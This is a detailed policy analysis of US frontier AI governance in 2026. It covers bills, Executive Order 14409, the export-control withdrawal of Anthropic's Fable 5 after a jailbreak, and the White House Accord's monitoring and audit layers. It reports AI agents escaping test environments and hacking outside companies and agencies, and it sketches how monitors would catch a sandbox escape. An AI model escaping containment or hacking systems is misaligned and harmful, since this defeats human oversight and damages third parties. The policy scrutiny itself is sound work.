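| Proposal | What it would make binding |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
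| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government requires them |
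| Bill to give the US centre a statute | No new duties for companies |

Schiff's bill would make the biggest change to enforcement, because a company would have to persuade the government to approve a model before releasing it, and releasing one without approval would be an obvious breach. Under SB 53, the state has to discover a breach and prove it after the event. However, a slow or poorly informed regulator would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and an approval system would need a much larger budget than the existing US centre has.

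The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see how a company works without waiting for it to disclose anything. It would also give people outside the company a remedy, which neither state law does. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and only one Republican backs the draft.

Under the committee bill to write the US centre into law, the centre would still rely on agreements to get access to models.

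All these bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for binding rules, but President Trump can still veto a bill.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies cannot reasonably follow a different AI law in every state. In 2025, House Republicans first tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

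On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York's law as part of the growing conflict that followed. The order did not cancel any state law, which a president cannot do alone. An agency must persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or Congress must pass a law overriding it.

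In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act of July still aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

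The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. New York rewrote its law to match California's, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work needed to comply with the other. Overriding both laws would simplify little for companies. It would also make their safety frameworks voluntary again unless Congress imposed equivalent duties.

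## Voluntary testing under government pressure in the United States, April–August 2026

Without a federal law on frontier AI, the Trump administration had to persuade companies to submit new models for testing. In spring 2026 it signed more testing agreements and drafted a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave other developers a reason to cooperate.

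### Why the administration returned to testing

The administration took up pre-release testing again a year after dropping "safety" from its institute's name, because of a model that was very good at hacking. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026, and a preview version took over the British institute's small test network that month. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the June executive order to the announcement. Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

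Hacking also fitted the administration's view of which dangers counted. In 2025 Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity first. A model breaking into a network is a very clear example of such a risk, so officials could return to testing without admitting that they had been wrong about safety.

In July, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then said that some of its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). These disclosures came too late to explain the June order, but they came just before the administration finished its testing scheme and made it harder to argue that no scheme was needed.

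### More agreements, and models without safeguards

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five companies. MeriTalk reported that Chris Fall, the centre's new director, said the agreements would help it expand its work "at a critical moment".

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and study their abilities and security. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is useful because a tester who gets a refusal from an ordinary version learns little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights.

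### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. The White House had planned a ceremony for 21 May and invited leading AI executives, but postponed it over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. The planned ceremony probably explains why some accounts date the order to May.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The cut was therefore either made before the leak or was one of very few changes made after it.

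The difference matters to companies because models improve quickly. At the five-month doubling rate that the British institute measured, the length of hacking tasks models can complete grows by about 15% in one month and 52% in three. A company that waited 90 days to release its model would face much stronger competing models.

The testing scheme is in section 3 of White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and it concerns only hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set it up with other agencies. It works as follows:

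1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
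4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though many summaries describe it as ending at public release, which may come later. Thirty days is the maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a company that handed over a model one day before the partners got it would still comply. The British and American institutes had complained in 2024 that short access made their results less reliable.

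Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it consistently across companies. The agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, but publishing the threshold alone would reveal much less.

The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Formally, it gave the most sensitive part of the centre's testing mandate to intelligence and security agencies less than a month after CAISI had signed its new agreements. CAISI nevertheless continued testing, as the events of June showed.

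Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order cites none for this purpose. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act to require companies to report.

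The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that believed it faced a de facto licensing requirement could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

### How Anthropic lost two models for eighteen days

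Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

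At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply and that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

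The government had learned of a report describing how researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, got past Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it.

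Anthropic later tried the examples from the Amazon report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no technical findings.

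On 26 June Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios (2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

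Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

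- earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

These promises resemble those of 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic says they partly describe what it was already doing. But this time Anthropic made them while it was negotiating to get its best product back on sale.

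According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global (2026)).

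### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing this at the government's request. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

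On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction therefore lasted about twelve days, and no law had required it.

OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and some evidence supports this. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But the request to limit the launch came while Anthropic's best model was still unavailable, and OpenAI almost certainly considered what might happen if it refused.

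### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters have been fairly common for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and usually concern specific buyers. This letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

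Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis "facially plausible". Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A model's weights fit this description quite well, but ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer.

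Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and cannot easily justify a ban on Canadians and Germans. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law may not cover it.

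The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. If a foreign company could copy much of what a model can do this way, giving it access would resemble exporting the technology. The essay argues that the rules do not treat releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. By that logic, the possibility of slow and imperfect copying is not enough to make access an export of the technology.

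The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so no court ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

### A framework that nobody has published

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early July officials were negotiating with the companies over standards that would set benchmarks and timetables for new models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. On 3 August, two days after the order's 60 days ran out, a White House official said that the voluntary tests were final. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

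The official did not explain how the government would measure models or report the results. The framework is known to exclude open models, but few of its other features are public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy on the leading Chinese open models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right, since a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer a model to the NSA. But the exclusion leaves a gap, because Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the report that got Fable 5 withdrawn.

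Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of presidential power, requested the framework in August under freedom of information law and sued four government bodies for it on 1 September. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare.

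In 2024, NIST announced who had signed its testing agreements and roughly what they covered. The August framework is more secretive, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise because they do not know what it promised. It is also unknown whether participating companies may share unreleased models with foreign governments, which matters greatly to the British institute.

### Does this amount to licensing?

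Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his Lawfare article. He had made the full argument earlier, in a piece for the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licensing system, he wrote, but together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He saw the use of export controls against one company as an implicit threat to all the others.

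People with different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning technology think tank, called the June order a de facto "involuntary" licensing regime and said the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

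The strongest evidence for this reading comes from Kessler, an official in charge of export licences. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could use them on anyone who ignored the voluntary process in the June order.

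One can also reasonably argue that this is not licensing. A licensing system normally forbids anyone from releasing a product without permission, and no such rule exists here. Anthropic released Fable 5 without asking for a licence, and the government did not penalise it for this after the two sides settled. OpenAI had been cooperating before the letter to Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

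The controls may also have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, as Christakis accepts in *The Anthropic episode*, though he thinks they may equally have been misguided or disproportionate. Conner concedes that another administration might have done the same. A government that believes a model on sale to hundreds of millions of people can be used as a weapon will want to act within hours, and no other American law offered an obvious way to do so.

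On balance, "licensing" describes Anthropic's situation during the 18 days when it needed a licence for foreign users. The term is too strong for the other companies, based on what is publicly known. They faced a threat that the government had shown it was willing to carry out, and they could not know when it would do so again. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) expressed the same doubt more cautiously, asking how voluntary the review really was after the action against Anthropic.

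### Leverage as a way of enforcing promises

The government cannot order a company to submit a model for testing, but it has wide discretion in using other powers over the company, such as deciding what it may export and whether to buy its products. If the government uses one of these powers once and seriously harms a company, others will probably agree to later requests without an order, even if the power has nothing to do with their voluntary commitments.

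Procurement can work the same way. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The EFF, a digital rights group, considers this retaliation for the company's public refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or spy on Americans. The sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, but a court blocked them with a preliminary injunction.

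| Government action in 2026 | What the law required of the company | Likely cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Nothing | None stated |
| The June order | Nothing | None in the text, but Kessler later mentioned export controls |
| Letter to Anthropic | A licence for any foreign user | Penalties under export law |
| Request to OpenAI | Nothing | Perhaps a similar letter |
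| Pentagon sanctions on Anthropic | Nothing about testing | Hundreds of millions of dollars, had the court not intervened |

This kind of government leverage is quick and strong. The letter to Anthropic took two models off the market in one evening and led to new safeguards and four new commitments in less than three weeks. By contrast, California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but only after the Attorney General discovers and proves the breach.

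But it did not enforce a promise. Anthropic had given the government access for testing before the release, as promised. Nobody accused the company of breaking its testing agreement, and it had never promised to withdraw a model whenever someone found a jailbreak. Companies can therefore face this kind of pressure even when they keep their promises, and may avoid it after breaking them if they are on good terms with the government. This gives them less reason to keep promises and more reason to please officials.

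The most obvious harm is the loss of predictability. In his letter, Lutnick named no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little work an attack then takes, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. With an agreed scale like this, developers would at least know in advance what might cause trouble, though companies should not be the only ones to write it.

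Courts offered companies limited protection. The injunction against the Pentagon shows that judges can stop a government from misusing its power over contracts. Export controls are harder to contest in practice, because a letter imposing them can be secret and takes effect immediately, and the company loses customers every day it stays in force. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive, but complied and negotiated. Most companies in its position would probably do the same, even with a good legal case.

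Kessler confirmed that his bureau had sent the letter without consulting other departments, although it would have consulted them on a licence application. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all.

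Unequal treatment is the most serious problem. The government asked OpenAI to limit a model but ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. At the time, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon sanctions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls and said they showed that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, because Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not yet released its own. But the government has published neither its evidence nor its standards, so it cannot easily show that it treated the two companies alike. Choosing the trusted partners raises the same problem, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order's only criteria are promoting secure innovation and protecting infrastructure.

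Critics of the June letter mostly want Congress to give the government a similar power, with limits. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An article in War on the Rocks proposes an agency that could restrict a model only after an independently validated finding and a written decision. Its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. Under those rules, the Commerce Department would have had to show what Fable 5 could do that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

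## The White House Accord and the second renaming of the US centre, September–December 2026

Critics of the June letter to Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government a power over model releases, with clear limits, but Congress passed no such law. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promise to set up checks on their own work. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By early November, the American testing centre had been renamed for the second time.

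### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document they signed has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

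1. Staff monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems or get access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
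4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The words about hacking are plainly a response to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies had promised in 2023 to test whether a model could help someone hack, and they now also took responsibility for hacking that a model did without being asked. The mention of alignment is also a change, because Lutnick's 2025 instructions to CAISI had not asked it to look for American models that escape control.

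Suppose an agent finds a way out of a test environment. Under the first layer, a monitor should detect that the agent is contacting an outside server and stop the run. The internal team should already have staged a similar escape to test whether the monitor catches it. The external auditor repeats some of those trials and reads the records of past alarms to see how staff responded. If the monitor failed twice last month, the board committee hears about it and asks the executives when they will fix it.

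Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. An advantage of this design is that one group may notice a fault that another overlooks or would rather not mention. But all the reviewers rely on the records that the first group keeps. If nobody logged the agent's network traffic, an auditor can report that the logs are missing but cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

A more basic limit is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. If a company releases a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the audit could still find nothing wrong, as long as the model's weak filter works as designed. None of the Accord's reported terms requires companies to set a threshold for intolerable risk and hold back a model that stays above it, as the Seoul commitments did.

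### The Accord beside the 2023 commitments

| | White House, 2023 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies in the end | Six executives and the president |
| Dangers | Weapons, hacking and social harms such as bias | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, hacking by the models themselves |
| Stage | Tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
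| Role of the board | None specified | A committee receives the reports and follows up problems |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model within scope | None reported |
| Model weights | Protect them against hackers and insiders | No separate promise reported |
| Watermarks, rewards for finding flaws, social research | Included | None reported |
| Cooperation | Share information about risks with each other and with governments | Meet regularly to update standards and best practices |
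| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues are in force | Whether or not the law requires the controls |
| Deadline or penalty | None | None reported |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on how a company governs itself. In 2023, outsiders helped test models but had no role in checking whether the company's precautions worked, and directors had no role. The second layer also asks for internal audits, which most published safety frameworks had lacked.

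The Accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments. The 2023 promise to publish a report on each new model was one of the few that anyone could check, and it caused Google trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Accord, the findings go to the board, and outsiders will see them only if the company chooses to publish them or a separate law requires it to.

The 2023 commitments still apply, though, at least on paper. The companies meant them to last until regulations replaced them, and the Accord is a voluntary agreement, not a regulation. Five of the six companies in the Accord signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI did not. Microsoft and Amazon also signed them but are not parties to the Accord, although Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models.

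An outsider could fairly easily check whether a company has an independent board committee for this work and whether it has hired an auditor. Listed companies such as Meta and Nvidia normally publish the membership and duties of their board committees. It is harder to tell whether the committee does anything. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so directors who displease him by delaying a model can lose their seats.

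Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and described it as "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the Accord gives nobody the right to go to court when it is broken, and the president's signature does not change this. It is therefore a public pledge, the weakest of the four grades of promise, which run up to statutory duty.

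A large developer could make its Accord promises more binding by writing the audits and board committee into its published safety framework, because ignoring them would then violate California's SB 53. This would partly restore the annual audit requirement that California's legislators dropped from the bill. A careful lawyer might advise the company to leave these promises out of the framework to avoid the legal risk.

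The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that they were committed to them in any case. This is friendlier to legislation than the 2023 text, which mentioned regulations mainly as the point at which the promises would end. But the signatories did not commit to supporting a particular bill, although one was already available. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required independent audits.

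### The defence of self-policing and its critics

Trump defended the arrangement. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, and said the companies understood they had to do it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg, whom Trump pulled forward to speak, said the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls".

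*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) includes a more detailed defence from outside government. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in making models safer, which detailed rules might also slow down.

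Another good argument from defenders is that the companies promise to monitor models during training. The summer's incidents happened during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model at that stage. A company can also start monitoring at once, while a new American law would take months or years.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies had already promised some of the steps or were already taking a version of them. OpenAI's board, for instance, set up a safety and security committee in 2024. This makes the promises more credible but less valuable, because a company gives up little by promising what it already does.

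Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected such failures to become more serious as models improve. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions fall on the public.

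The audits attract the most specific criticism. The Accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted, and the companies are to find their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but an auditor who depends on a company's fees does have a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes a finding can hire a different auditor the next year.

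Investors faced the same problem in accounting. After the scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditing has no such body and, unlike accounting, few agreed standards for what the auditor should examine. Two companies could both truthfully report passing an independent audit even if one auditor spent three months with unreleased models and the other a week reading policies.

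Amodei, one of the signatories, also treated the matter as unsettled. He said at the White House that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". Trump had promised earlier in the day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and he described its development as a race with China in which there is no second place. He seems unlikely to press a company to slow down because its auditor found a fault.

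Politics helps to explain why Trump wanted an agreement. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good. Trump said that at the same meeting the executives agreed to win over communities that oppose data centres, for example by giving more money to local schools. A voluntary pact let him respond to public fears without limiting the companies. This gave the White House more reason to announce the promises than to follow them up, though it does not make them worthless.

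### Who will watch the companies

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Rugaber and colleagues report that he suggested the committee would be formed, while The Straits Times reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and named no possible members. Nobody has since reported that he appointed the committee.

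On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The network expected him to name Jay Clayton, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, as his "AI czar". The commission polices what companies tell their investors, so leading it gave Clayton useful experience for judging audits and disclosures.

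Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the Force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. That is quite different from policing AI tools, so the Force does not obviously replace the board that Trump had talked about. It could still be useful, because the June order divided responsibility for testing among the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies, and someone needs to settle their disputes. But a president cannot give a new body power over companies unless an existing law supplies it, and the announcement gives no sign of one.

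By 8 November the White House had said that Trump had formally established the Force. He had also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Neither step shows the public whether the six companies are doing what they promised. Nearly six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke.

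CAISI would have been the natural choice. It had testing agreements with four of the six companies (all except Meta and Nvidia), and its staff can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. But by the autumn it was in poor condition to take on more work.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the 29 September order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications. The order applies only to the executive branch. Companies and courts can still write "AI", and the term remains in existing laws because an executive order cannot amend them.

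NIST complied within a day. On the afternoon of 30 September it updated its main web page on the subject, first published in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*. The page describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, and still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. The government also has a portal at SI.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which applies the new term to older policies. It lists a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack".

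Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task, and many of them consider building one especially dangerous. If officials also use "super intelligence" for chatbots and spam filters, they need another term for that system. The portal already uses the term in both senses, since its statement that America is "in a race for Super Intelligence" makes sense only if the country does not yet have it.

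### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently follows from the order. The change probably happened between 29 September and 8 November, when ABC News used the new name and wrote that the centre had been called CAISI "until recently". Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would have satisfied the order. Whoever chose the name also added "Advancing" and put innovation before standards, which kept the abbreviation close to the old one.

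The new order of the words in the centre's name has little significance. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he published a list of tasks that differed from the old one. The second renaming came with no reported change of task. ABC News still describes the centre's job as assessing the safety of new AI systems, and the centre remains part of NIST. The changes that mattered to its work had other causes, and several had begun months before the renaming.

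### A small centre without a permanent director

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was presumably Chris Fall, who was director when the centre signed its testing agreements in May. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. The head of an agency of several thousand people has little time for a small testing team, and companies negotiating over access to a model may reasonably doubt that the centre's leadership will last.

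The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The centre's budget is the same as in 2024, although it now has agreements with five companies instead of two and also evaluates Chinese models. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing time. The British institute has more than 100 technical specialists. The House committee's bill would permit the US centre $20 million a year, about a quarter of the British figure.

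OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the people who test their products, but a stronger centre could suit OpenAI. Developers would then deal with technical staff who understand their models, and might be less likely to receive a sudden letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress were already asking about this in August, so it stopped before the Accord, the order on super intelligence and the new name. The government has given no public reason. Some likely explanations are innocent, such as the centre's loss of staff and the use of a classified benchmark for much of the testing under the June order. Neither explains a complete stop very well, because in 2025 the centre published detailed results on DeepSeek and Kimi without revealing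 anything secret.

Because CAISI has not published its evaluations, one dispute is already harder to judge. The public has only Anthropic's word that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. Publishing the evaluations would show which attacks CAISI tried and whether it had any reservations, so a company could no longer quote only the praise without readers being able to check.

ABC News compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI centre still runs tests, but it no longer publishes the results and cannot set binding standards.

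### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials with knowledge of the discussions told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and they did not say publicly which office it was. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim rests on these two accounts, and its details could be wrong.

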